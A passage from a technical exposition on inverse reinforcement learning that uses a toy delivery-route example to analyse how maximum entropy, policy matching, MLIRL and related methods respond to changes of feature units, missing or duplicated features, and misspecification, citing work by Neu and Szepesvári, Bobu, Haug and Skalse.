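The experiment is good evidence that maximum entropy predicts noisy human behaviour well with a sensible set of features. It doesn't show how much the predictions depend on the choice of features, because Ziebart and colleagues gave the learned models the same description of the roads. They called this feature space small and left time of day and weather for future work.

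## Why a change of units leaves the maximum-entropy answer alone, and when it does not

The taxi features included miles of road and numbers of turns, which have no common unit. If Ziebart and colleagues had recorded kilometres instead of miles, the exact maximum of their likelihood would have given the same predictions. Neu and Szepesvári explained in 2009 that policy matching and maximum entropy avoid the scaling problem because they measure distances between distributions.

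In that article, each method minimises some dissimilarity between the demonstrations and the behaviour that a weight vector produces. The projection method uses a distance measured in the designer's units. Maximum entropy uses an estimate, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the model's. This divergence compares probabilities, such as 0.4 for route B, which have no units. Neu and Szepesvári did not write out a proof that a change of units leaves the maximum-entropy answer alone, but it is short.

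### The proof

Suppose a designer replaces the features φ with φ′ = Mφ, where M is an invertible matrix. The feature totals of each trajectory change from f(τ) to Mf(τ). For any weights w in the old features, let w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w. Then

w′·f′(τ) = wᵀM⁻¹Mf(τ) = w·f(τ)

Every trajectory therefore keeps its reward, so the exponential of that reward, the normalising constant Z, the trajectory's probability and the likelihood of the recorded trips also stay the same. Each w has exactly one partner w′ and vice versa, so the two designers are choosing from the same set of distributions, and the same distribution maximises the likelihood for both.

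The entropy version of the problem gives this result without using weights. An exact feature match doesn't depend on units, so both designers allow the same distributions. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so both also choose the same distribution from that set. The argument also covers maximum causal entropy and the distribution over policies, because both use the features only in the matching constraint.

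Counting the battery savings on the delivery routes in half-minutes changes route B's features to (4, 2) and route C's to (1, 8). The fitted weights change from (0.139, 0.139) to (0.139, 0.069). Route B's reward is still 4·0.139 + 2·0.069 = 0.69, or ln 2. Route C still has the same reward, so the probabilities are still 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the features are parcels and parcels plus minutes, the weights are (0, 0.139) and the probabilities are the same. The 2009 remark was about scaling, but the proof also covers mixed features.

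The proof requires only that the weights and features appear in the objective solely through their product, the reward. Comparing distributions is one way to meet this condition. Maximum margin planning would also meet it if its penalty on the weights were removed, because its slack depends only on the scores of plans. The projection method does not meet it, because the distance between feature totals contains no weights to offset a change of units.

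### Policy matching

Policy matching also has this property, although it compares single decisions instead of whole trajectories. Neu and Szepesvári designed it in 2007 to combine two ways of imitating someone. A learner can copy the demonstrator's action in each state directly, but then it has little to go on in states the demonstrator rarely visits. A learned reward can guide behaviour in those states. Policy matching therefore judges a reward by how well it reproduces the recorded actions:

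1. Estimate from the record how often the demonstrator takes each action in each visited state. Call this π̂(a | s).
2. For the current weights, compute Q*(s, a), the total reward for taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards.
3. Turn these values into probabilities π_w(a | s) proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/η), where the temperature η controls how often the model makes mistakes.
4. Change the weights to reduce the loss J(w) = ½ Σ μ̂(s) [π_w(a | s) − π̂(a | s)]², where μ̂(s) is the share of recorded steps spent in state s, and return to step 2.

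Step 4 requires the derivative of the action probabilities:

∂π_w(a | s)/∂w = (π_w(a | s)/η) · [Φ(s, a) − Σ_b π_w(b | s)Φ(s, b)]

Here Φ(s, a) is the vector of expected feature totals from taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally. If the demonstrator takes an action more often than the model predicts, the update raises the weights of features whose expected totals are higher after this action than after the alternatives.

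On the delivery tree, the earlier action-based weights, (0.277, 0.277), reproduce the demonstrator's choices when η = 1, so the loss is zero. When time is measured in half-minutes, the weights (0.277, 0.139) do the same.

The solution lies at a tie between B and C, where the optimal value has a kink and the derivative doesn't exist. Neu and Szepesvári prove that such points have measure zero, but the solution falls on one when the demonstrator is indifferent between two routes. The missing derivative does no harm here because the loss is already zero.

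The loss is harder to minimise than the maximum-entropy objective. Neu and Szepesvári note in the 2009 article that the problem is convex only if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and visits every state. Otherwise, the search may end in a local minimum. A change of units doesn't change which reward functions are local minima, but it can change which one the search reaches.

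Natural gradients reduce this problem by measuring a step by how much it changes the policy. If H is the derivative of the policy with respect to the weights, the step is proportional to G⁻¹∇J, where G = HᵀH. In the new features the gradient is M∇J and G becomes MGMᵀ, so the effective step in the old weights is

Mᵀ(MGMᵀ)⁻¹M∇J = G⁻¹∇J

This is the same cancellation as in LEARCH. When G has no inverse, Neu and Szepesvári use a generalised inverse. The weights may then move differently, but for small steps the policy still changes in the same way.

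### When the units come back

The maximum-entropy answer is sure to stay the same only if the new features have the same span as the old ones. If the designer keeps only the difference, parcels minus minutes, as a feature, the demonstrator's average is 0, the fitted weight is 0, and the model gives each route a probability of one third. Taking the logarithm of the minutes, or sorting them into "short" and "long", can also change the span.

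M doesn't have to be square, however. If a designer records the battery savings in both minutes and seconds, the features can express the same rewards as before. The weights on the two battery features are no longer unique, but the maximum-entropy distribution is the same.

Shifting the zero of a feature can change the answer when trajectories differ in length. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 32 as well as multiplying by 1.8, and rescaling a feature to run from 0 to 1 usually means subtracting its minimum. If the designer adds b to the features at every step, the total reward of a trajectory with T steps changes by T(w·b). When all trajectories have the same number of steps, this adds the same amount to each and cancels out. Otherwise, the shift rewards or penalizes every extra step, depending on the sign of w·b. The designer can restore the invariance by including a constant feature,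 whose weight can absorb the shift.

A penalty on the weights makes the answer depend on the features' units again, even if the features have the right span. In their 2009 article, Neu and Szepesvári note that maximum entropy and policy matching avoid the scaling problem, but a few pages later they add λ‖w‖² to the objectives, including those of these two methods. The penalty makes both methods sensitive to scaling, as it does maximum margin planning. A Gaussian prior on the weights amounts to the same penalty.

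The search for the maximum can also depend on the units. The likelihood has the same peak in any units, but plain gradient steps follow the same square rule as the first step of the projection method. The table gives the predicted percentages for routes A, B and C from the full delivery record. The penalised version subtracts ½‖w‖² from the average log-likelihood per trip. The last column shows the model's predictions after one gradient step of size 0.3 from zero weights.

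| Battery unit | Exact maximum | Exact maximum with penalty | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 20, 40, 40 | 26.0, 39.0, 35.0 | 26.7, 40.8, 32.6 |
| Minute | 20, 40, 40 | 23.8, 38.1, 38.1 | 23.3, 38.4, 38.4 |
| Half-minute | 20, 40, 40 | 22.6, 37.6, 39.9 | 11.5, 25.6, 62.9 |

With either shortcut, a robot that takes the likeliest route chooses B if the designer counted in two-minute units and C if in half-minutes.

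More data reduces the influence of a fixed prior, because the log-likelihood of the whole record grows with every trip and the prior doesn't. A designer who tunes λ again for each data set may not get this benefit. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the penalty independent of scale, though mixing features still affects it. The designer could also penalise the variance of the reward across some fixed set of trajectories. This variance is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the feature totals, and it is the same for every invertible change of features. The ordinary penalty is also affected by duplicates. If a feature appears twice in the same unit, each copy can carry half the weight, which halves the penalty for the same total influence.

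Constraints on the weights can cause the same kind of problem. The maximum-likelihood method that Ratia and colleagues tested requires non-negative weights that add up to 1. For someone who values a parcel and a minute equally, the only such weights are (½, ½) in minutes, which make B worth 2.5. In half-minutes they are (⅔, ⅓), which make B worth 3.3. At a fixed temperature, this person therefore appears less prone to mistakes in the half-minute model. Tuning the temperature would correct this but would not help a designer whose mixed features need a negative weight.

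Taking more gradient steps reduces the error left by stopping early, but the number needed depends on the units. With time in minutes, one step of size 0.3 near the maximum removes at least 60% of the remaining error. In half-minutes, step sizes above about 0.17 overshoot and don't converge. In seconds, the limit on step size is about 0.0002, and just below it the learner needs roughly 2,000 steps to remove 63% of the part of the error that shrinks most slowly. Newton's method avoids this dependence on units because it divides the gradient by the curvature, and the units cancel as they do for natural gradients.

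If the likelihood has no maximum, the choice of units can affect the answer even with unlimited computing. Suppose the record is a single trip along B. Increasing the weights can bring B's predicted probability as close to 1 as desired, and many different rewards do this equally well. After one gradient step from zero weights, a saved minute is worth −0.29 parcels if the designer counts time in minutes, and −1.14 parcels if the designer counts in half-minutes. Both rewards rank B first among the three routes, but they could rank a new route differently. The final reward then depends partly on what ends the search, whether that is a penalty or a limit on the number of steps.

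### Where MLIRL belongs

The survey that makes the broad claim for maximum entropy puts MLIRL among the methods that are highly sensitive to the choice of features. The definition of MLIRL gives no reason for this as far as units are concerned. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, computes action values from a linear reward:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [average of Q(s′, a′) over actions a′]

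T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′. The average gives each action a′ a weight proportional to exp(βQ(s′, a′)), so good actions dominate it, and β plays the part of 1/η. The probability of an action in the model is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), and MLIRL looks for the weights that maximise

L(w) = Σ ln π_w(a | s)

over all recorded steps. In one of Vroman's examples, a single path across a 5-by-5 grid goes around some puddles. Many other shortest paths would have reached the goal, so the recorded path becomes more probable if puddles have a lower reward than dry ground.

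The weights appear in L only through w·φ, and Vroman adds no penalty, so the proof applies. Rescaling or mixing the features changes neither the best attainable likelihood nor the policies that achieve it. Ratia and colleagues also show that maximising this kind of likelihood amounts to policy matching with a logarithmic loss instead of a squared one.

MLIRL's objective is not sensitive to scaling, but the procedure Vroman used to fit the weights may be. It starts from random weights and takes plain gradient steps for a set number of iterations, which Vroman chose by trying several numbers and keeping the one with the best results. The random starting weights and the plain steps both depend on the designer's units. Maximum entropy fitted with a fixed number of plain gradient steps has the same weakness, and so did the plain-gradient version of policy matching in 2007. The survey's division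 between MLIRL and the two exempt methods therefore doesn't hold up, whether the methods are compared by objective or by fitting procedure.

| Method | How the designer's units affect the result | Survey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, max-margin | Distance between feature totals | Highly sensitive |
| MWAL | Limits on the weights | Highly sensitive |
| Maximum margin planning | Penalty on the weights | Highly sensitive |
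| LEARCH with linear regression | No effect | Highly sensitive |
| MLIRL | Only through the search | Highly sensitive |
| Policy matching | Only through the search | Less affected |
| Maximum entropy | Only through the search | Less affected |

The last three rows assume no penalty or constraint on the weights. The proof doesn't cover missing or surplus features, so the verdicts might still be right about those, but showing that MLIRL handles them worse than policy matching does would require a separate argument.

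Vroman's comparison of methods did not vary the features. It used a 16-by-16 grid divided into 16 regions. Each region had one feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. With enough demonstrations, MLIRL and policy matching earned the most reward. The maximum causal entropy method gave its largest weight to the second-best region instead of the best, but it ran for 100 iterations while the other methods ran for 1,000.

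### The parser study

In 2009, Neu and Szepesvári compared more of these methods on a much larger problem, parsing sentences into trees. They treated parsing as a decision process in which a state is a partly built tree, an action extends the tree by applying a grammar rule, and the reward for an action is the score of its rule. A finished tree is a trajectory, and the trees in the Penn Treebank are the demonstrations.

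Each feature was 1 when the parser used a particular rule and 0 otherwise, and the learner had to fit 3,392 weights. The sentences had at most 15 words. Neu and Szepesvári replaced the sum over all trees in the maximum-entropy method with a sum over the 50 highest-scoring trees.

They scored the parsers by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The baseline was a grammar that scored each rule based on how often it occurs in the training trees. The table gives results with a penalty on the weights. The last column comes from ten-fold cross-validation, with the standard deviation in brackets. In this procedure, each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

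| Method | F1 on one test set | Error reduction | F1 in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.47% | – | 86.12% (0.80) |
| Perceptron | 86.73% | 14.6% | 87.25% (0.75) |
| MWAL | 87.02% | 16.4% | 86.09% (0.95) |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69% | 20.7% | 88.16% (0.67) |
| Maximum margin planning | 88.11% | 23.4% | 87.91% (0.87) |
| Policy matching | 88.58% | 26.5% | 88.46% (0.64) |

On the single test set, policy matching seemed clearly better than maximum entropy, with an error reduction of 26.46% against 20.73%. Under cross-validation, Neu and Szepesvári found no significant difference among these two methods and maximum margin planning. Without the penalty, maximum margin planning had the highest average of the three, at 88.45%. All three still did better than MWAL and the perceptron.

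The cross-validation does not include the projection method. It reached an F1 of only 76.81%, well below the baseline, when trained on the same 20 sections of the treebank and scored on the same single test set. This is hard to reconcile with the article's introduction, where Neu and Szepesvári call projection, MWAL and the perceptron essentially indistinguishable. They also ran projection without the mixing step that its guarantee depends on.

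Maximum entropy's F1 varied the least across four rules for setting the step size. It stayed between 86.8% and 87.3%, while policy matching ranged from 86.8% to 88.0% and maximum margin planning from 86.3% to 88.0%. This is mildly reassuring about early stopping, but only for this set of features.

Neu and Szepesvári did not change the units of their binary features, but doing so would probably have changed the maximum-entropy parser, because they trained it in ways the proof does not cover. They penalised its weights in the regularised runs, divided each gradient by its length before taking a step, and kept the parser from whichever of 100 passes through the data did best on a separate set of sentences.

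## When a relevant feature is missing

If the designer never records the battery savings in any form, the demonstrator's reward falls outside the span of the learner's features. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations is then no longer guaranteed to earn as much reward as the demonstrator, though maximum entropy might still limit the shortfall.

### What an exact match no longer controls

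Split the true reward into a part that the features can express and a remainder:

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + ε(s, a)

Let e(π) be the average discounted total of ε under policy π, and eₑ the same average for the demonstrator. Then

value of π − value of the demonstrator = w·(μ(π) − μₑ) + [e(π) − eₑ]

Matching the features makes the first term zero. Gleave and Toyer assume that the demonstrator's reward is linear in the given features, which removes the second term. If the reward is not linear in those features, the second term remains, and the matching constraint does not restrict it because the constraint does not contain ε.

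The split is not unique. With parcels as the only feature, w = 2 leaves remainders of 0, −3 and 3 for routes A, B and C, while w = 0 leaves 0, 5 and 5. The choice of w does not affect the gap, because the first term is zero for every w once the features match.

If ε has magnitude at most δ at every step, the gap is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), so a small omission does limited harm. But a designer who could give a value for δ would already know a good deal about the missing part of the reward.

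### The routes with parcels alone

Without the battery feature, the learner only has to average two parcels per trip, so 4p_B + p_C = 2. The three probabilities add up to 1, so p_A = 3p_B − 1, and p_B can be anywhere from one third to one half. The true value of a mix is 5(1 − p_A), which falls from 5.0 to 2.5 as p_B rises across that range. Every mix in the table delivers two parcels on average.

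| Mix | A | B | C | Battery minutes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Projection, started from A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Projection, started from C | 0% | 33% | 67% | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Projection, started from an even mix | 29% | 43% | 29% | 1.57 | 3.57 |
| Maximum entropy | 27% | 42% | 30% | 1.64 | 3.64 |

If the projection method starts from policy A, it is two parcels short of the demonstrator, so it moves halfway towards B, the policy that delivers the most. If it starts from C, it is only one parcel short and moves a third of the way towards B. Both runs match the demonstrator's deliveries exactly after one step, so a smaller tolerance would not help. Whether the learner earns 2.5 or 5.0 depends only on the starting policy, which is chosen arbitrarily.

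Maximum entropy gives the same answer wherever the search starts. The fitted weight is 0.111 per parcel, and the resulting mix earns 3.64, somewhat less than the demonstrator. How much this matters depends on what the battery is worth. If the demonstrator values a saved minute at v, the value gap is v times the difference in average minutes. The projection run from A loses 1.5v, the run from C gains v, and maximum entropy loses 0.36v. All three gaps grow without limit as v grows, and they would change sign if the demonstrator wanted the battery drained. Maximum entropy stays near the middle of the possible range, which is sensible for a learner that knows nothing about v.

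The exponential formula only partly explains this moderation. A projection run that starts from an even mix of the three routes ends at 3.57, which is almost the same. Other probabilistic methods also give moderate results. If the robot picks its route in a single decision, MLIRL maximises the same likelihood as maximum entropy, so it also returns 3.64. Policy matching, with a temperature of 1, gives about 3.62. This example gives no reason to call MLIRL highly sensitive and the other two less so.

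More trips do not change the answer, because the average stays at two parcels. The worst-case guarantee on log loss still holds, and the predictions are only slightly worse, with an expected loss of 1.080 per trip compared with 1.055 when both features are present.

The learned reward is a bigger problem than the predictions. It scores the routes 0, 0.44 and 0.11, wrongly ranking B above C. A robot that always takes the best-scoring route takes B and gets a reward of 5, which happens to be fine. But if the record came from the person with true weights (1, 3), the robot does worse than the demonstrator and misses a route worth nearly twice as much.

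### Ten copies of the same route

Maximum entropy spreads probability over trajectories, so the number of trajectories of each kind can affect the result. Suppose the depot has ten parallel lanes that all count as route A (no parcels, no battery saved), and the map lists each lane as a separate trajectory. The demonstrator has no preference among the lanes and still takes one of them on 20% of trips. The table shows the maximum entropy results for this case when parcels are the only feature, and the results if B or C had ten versions instead.

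| Route with ten versions | A | B | C | Weight per parcel | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 42.4% | 30.4% | 0.11 | 3.64 |
| A | 44.0% | 48.0% | 8.0% | 0.60 | 2.80 |
| B | 34.5% | 44.8% | 20.7% | −0.51 | 3.28 |
| C | 3.5% | 34.5% | 62.0% | 0.57 | 4.83 |

Adding more lanes to A pushes the value towards 2.5, and adding more to C pushes it towards 5.0, the same two extremes that the projection method reached from different starting policies. Extra lanes can also produce any matching mix in between, because a learner that starts with lanes in the right proportions does not need to reweight them. For example, with one lane for A and two each for B and C, an even spread over the five lanes already matches the record. The learner would then reproduce the demonstrator's shares exactly but give parcels zero weight. With ten lanes for B the weight is negative, and a robot that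 maximised the learned reward would take route A every time and earn zero.

Maximum entropy removes the dependence on a starting policy, but the result then depends on how the designer lists the alternatives. That list often reflects arbitrary modeling choices. For example, a finer map has a larger number of nearly identical paths through some areas than through others.

With both features present, copies of a route cannot change the value of a mix that matches the demonstrator's feature averages, because those averages determine the value. In the three-route example, copying A doesn't change the routes' shares either. Its ten lanes receive 2% each, B and C keep 40% each, and the mix is worth 4.0. But copies do change the weights. With ten versions of A, each weight rises from 0.139 to 0.599, which preserves the ranking of the routes. With ten versions of B, the weights become about (−0.475,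 0.292), which ranks B below A. So when the features are complete, copies don't harm a robot that samples from the fitted distribution, but someone who reads the demonstrator's preferences off the weights can still be misled.

Researchers who study human choice call this the duplicates problem. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) addresses it for robots that learn from people. Its model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), treats trajectories with identical features as one option and divides that option's probability equally among them. For the routes, LESS gives the same 27%, 42% and 30% however many lanes A has. With both features, it again gives weights of 0.139.

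Bobu and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by showing online participants a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between two equally short paths, one on each side, and 47.5% took the left. A second group, of 37 people, chose between the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The exponential model predicts that the left path's share will fall to 23%, and LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the exponential model's prediction but not from that of LESS, though with 37 people the test can't rule out a moderate effect of the extra paths. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

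Real trajectories are rarely exact duplicates, so the full version of LESS measures similarity by degrees:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / (total similarity of τ to all trajectories)

In LESS, similarity decreases with the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, at a rate tuned to the data. A single rate can compensate for a change of scale that affects all features equally, but not for switching only the battery feature from minutes to seconds. A designer who adopts LESS to fix the counting of routes therefore makes the answer depend on units again.

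LESS also measures similarity using only the features it has. Suppose another route delivers one parcel and saves no battery. If parcels are the only feature, this route looks identical to C, although it is worth 1 and C is worth 5. Bobu and colleagues tested LESS with an incomplete feature set, and it still inferred the simulated demonstrator's reward more accurately than the exponential model did. But the withheld features, a path's average horizontal and vertical position, affected only which paths the demonstrator treated as similar, not the reward, so the test does not cover a missing feature in the sense used here. Bobu and colleagues are cautious about the result and suggest that designers can compare whole trajectories instead of features.

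In large problems the list of alternatives is usually a random sample, because the learner can't add up all possible trajectories. Bobu and colleagues measured how much the inferred reward varied between samples when a robot arm learned from single demonstrations by 12 people. On a task that involved keeping a mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the exponential model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, and the two did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, LESS was less consistent. Bobu and colleagues think the exponential model then relies mainly on the few demonstrations with unusual features, which makes its answer stable but not necessarily right.

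### Teaching risk

How much can a learner lose by seeing the wrong features? Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, answer this for a teacher whose reward is w∗·φ, with w∗ of length 1, and a learner who sees only Lφ for some matrix L. The matrix might drop some features or blend several into one. They define the teaching risk as

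ρ = the largest value of w∗·v over all v with Lv = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The vectors v with Lv = 0 are changes in the features that the learner cannot see, and ρ is the length of the part of w∗ that lies among them. It is 0 exactly when the true reward is in the learner's span, and 1 when the learner sees nothing that matters. If the learner matches the teacher in every feature it can see, then

|value gap| ≤ ρ · ‖μ(π) − μₑ‖

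where the distance on the right covers all the true features, including the unseen ones. When the match is only within a distance d, the bound becomes d/σ + ρD. Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which L scales a direction orthogonal to all the unseen ones. Better matching shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone.

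With parcels alone, ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The projection run from A falls 1.5 battery minutes short, so the first bound limits the loss to 1.06. Converted back to weights of (1, 1), this is 1.5, exactly what the run loses. The general bound is looser, at 4.24. ρ depends on units. Measuring battery use in half-minutes lowers it to 0.45 but doubles the distance it multiplies, so a low teaching risk is reassuring only in combination with that distance.

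Haug and colleagues give an example in which demonstrating the optimal policy is a poor way to teach. An agent walks along a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, starting anywhere with equal probability. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, but its mirror image, which goes left, visits the middle cell just as often. A learner that matches how often the optimal policy visits the middle cell may therefore end up with the worst possible behaviour. A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour gets less reward but is safer to learn from, because the mirror image of that policy does only mild harm.

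Maximum entropy would avoid the worst case in this example. The row and the learner's single feature are symmetric, and the maximum-entropy solution is unique, so the learner must go left as often as right. The true value of this behavior is exactly zero, which is again between the best and worst cases, but the learner has learned nothing about which end the teacher preferred.

Haug and colleagues propose teaching the learner features as well as behaviour. In each round, the teacher tells the learner about the one feature that most reduces the teaching risk, ρ, and the learner then imitates again with the projection method. They ran 100 experiments on 20-by-20 grids with 70 randomly generated features available to teach. This rule clearly outperformed teaching features at random and did nearly as well as a much slower rule that simulated the learner's progress for each candidate feature.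 In separate tests, the learner's performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But learners with a high risk often did well anyway, particularly when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, because the agent then needs to know of only one good place, even if it is far away.

Computing ρ requires knowing w∗, so the method suits a teacher who knows what matters and can add a sensor or explain a concept. It doesn't help an observer who doesn't know what the demonstrator cares about.

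### Noticing that something is missing

An observer without the true weights can still ask whether any weights explain the behaviour well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this question into an estimate. They use the exponential model with the weights θ fixed at length 1 and a separate number β for how closely the person follows them:

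p(τ) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(τ))

Φ(τ) holds the trajectory's feature totals, and the sign is negative because θ describes costs. A β of zero means random behaviour, and a very large β means near-perfect optimisation. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over θ and β. If the most probable β is low for every θ, the person seems to act at random whatever they care about, so the robot can stop and ask, or disregard the input.

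In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights.

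The method gave misleading results in two variations. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. In the second, people tried to keep the cup near the table, which the robot did have a feature for. They lowered it gradually, whereas the mathematically optimal path lowers it at once, so single demonstrations looked poorly explained. Pooling all 12 demonstrations fixed the second problem. In the first variation, the pooled confidence was lower than for a well-explained task, but the result still slightly favored the laptop.

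The delivery routes show why correlation is hard to overcome. If C is closed, parcels and battery savings rise together, and a reward of 1.25 per parcel reproduces the true rewards of A and B exactly, so the observer cannot detect the missing feature. When C reopens, that reward gives C a value of 1.25 instead of 5.

The other difficulty is that a more careless demonstrator can also lower the fitted β, even when the feature set is complete. On the full delivery record, β is 0.196 with both features and 0.111 with parcels alone, but noisier behaviour could also produce the lower value. β also depends on the features' units, because θ has a fixed length. Counting parcels by the dozen would raise 0.111 to 1.33. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that β has no universal meaning, so a designer needs examples of behaviour that the features explain well, measured in the same units, to set a threshold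 for β.

An observer who can see which routes the demonstrator took can check the model more directly by comparing predicted and recorded route shares. With parcels as the only feature, maximum entropy predicts shares of 27%, 42% and 30%, while the recorded shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. A standard likelihood-ratio test would typically detect this difference at the 5% level after about 80 trips. The designer could not tell from the test whether the features or the exponential model of behaviour were at fault.

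Bobu and colleagues also adapted their method to physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed mostly sideways and the cup ended up slightly nearer the table, the person probably wasn't trying to change its distance from the table, so the robot barely changes its weights. In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm on four tasks. This method ended significantly closer to the desired trajectory's features than one with a fixed β when the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, and did equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the robot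 only avoids learning something false and still lacks the feature.

### What the misspecification theorems cover

There is substantial theory on when IRL works despite wrong assumptions, but most of it concerns assumptions about behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that assumes one rule for turning rewards into behaviour while the demonstrator follows another. They ask whether, with unlimited data, the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, or ranks all policies in the same order.

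A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no deviation from that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the action-based rule that policy matching uses, recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the optimal ones most often. The maximum causal entropy model preserves the ranking of policies if the learner is wrong only about how random the demonstrator is, but not if the behavioural model is wrong in any other way. If the learned reward must have exactly the right optimal policies, none of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

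The ten lanes of route B are a small example of a learner assuming the wrong set of alternatives. The demonstrator treated the lanes as one option and the learner counted ten, so the learned reward ranked B below A even with both features present. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong set of alternatives can be catastrophic in some cases.

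All-or-nothing criteria make small errors look as bad as large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards, with zero meaning that both rank all policies identically. They still conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They are mainly concerned with learning what someone wants, and accept that a wrong reward may do no harm when a robot only has to imitate.

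Skalse and Abate show that restricting the reward to a particular set, such as weighted sums of chosen features, changes these results little. But they assume that the true reward belongs to that set, which is false when a feature is missing. They also assume that the learner never observes behaviour that its model rules out, and the delivery record breaks this assumption too. With parcels as the only feature, the exponential model gives B and C equal shares only when the weight is zero, and then A has an equal share as well, so no weight can produce shares of 20%, 40% and 40% for A, B and C.

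## Surplus features and too few demonstrations

Recording every feature that could matter would guard against omissions, but the learner would have to estimate the demonstrator's average total for each one from the same trajectories. Abbeel and Ng point out that one feature for every combination of state and action would be enough to express any reward. On their 128-by-128 grid with four actions, that would mean 65,536 features. Matching all 65,536 totals exactly would reproduce every accident in the trajectories and treat any combination missing from them as one that never occurs in the demonstrator's behavior.

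### A good route that the record lacks

Suppose the depot has a fourth route, D, replacing the D of the earlier examples. It delivers three parcels and saves two minutes of battery, and is worth 5, as much as B and C. The demonstrator chooses by the exponential formula with weights of 0.139, and so takes A with probability 1/7 and each of the other routes with probability 2/7. The chance that five trips include none along D is (5/7)⁵, or about 19%. Suppose this happens, and the demonstrator takes A once, B twice and C twice.

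With parcels and minutes as the only features, maximum entropy works fairly well. It gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 20%, 23%, 31% and 26%. The weights are (0.007, 0.112), which understates the value of parcels because D is missing from the demonstrations, and its absence lowers the average number of deliveries from 2.29 to 2. The learner still rates D well above A.

Now the designer adds a surplus feature that is 1 on route D and 0 elsewhere. Its average in the record is 0, so exact matching forces the probability of D to zero, and the weight on the new feature falls towards minus infinity. By luck, the other two weights return to their true values of 0.139. But if roadworks later close B and C, the robot will take A, which is worth nothing, instead of D. The expected log loss on new trips is infinite, because the demonstrator does take D and the model gives it probability zero.

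More trips would soon fix the problem in this example, since the chance of missing D in 20 trips is about 0.1%. They help less when the number of features also grows. In a network of 1,000 routes with a marker for each, a model fitted to five trips gives at least 995 routes a probability of zero.

In *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) describe the same failure in a different field. They used maximum entropy to map where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. Some of their features were thresholds, such as 1 wherever the temperature exceeds a given value and 0 elsewhere. With a threshold at every possible value, exact matching gives zero probability to any value at which no one has seen the species.

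### Features that always occur together

Surplus features also cause trouble when they correlate with relevant ones. Suppose the designer counts stops as well as parcels and minutes, and the robot delivers exactly one parcel per stop on routes A, B and C. The fitted weights on parcels and stops must then sum to 0.139, but any split of that total predicts the recorded trips equally well.

The division of weight between parcels and stops starts to matter when a new route separates the two features. Route E delivers six parcels to one office in a single stop and saves no battery, so it is worth 6, more than any other route. If parcels have the whole weight, E scores 0.83 and beats B and C, which score 0.69. If stops have the whole weight, E scores 0.14, and if the weight is divided equally, it scores 0.49. In both cases the robot passes up the best route.

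A light penalty on the squared weights leads to the equal division. If the designer records seconds at the door instead of the number of stops, and each stop takes 30 seconds, the same penalty puts almost all the weight on door time, so the robot's rating of E depends on the designer's choice of units.

If E was available all along and the demonstrator happened not to take it, the record separates the two features, but misleadingly. Every recorded trip had as many parcels as stops, and E has five more parcels than stops, so exact matching forces E's probability to zero. The weight on parcels then falls without limit while the weight on stops rises, which wrongly implies that the demonstrator dislikes parcels and likes stopping.

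### How many demonstrations k features need

The standard bounds start from a single feature. Suppose its total along a trajectory, after rescaling, lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over m independent trips misses the true average by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2τ²m). With k features, the chance that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most k times as large. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

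m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²)

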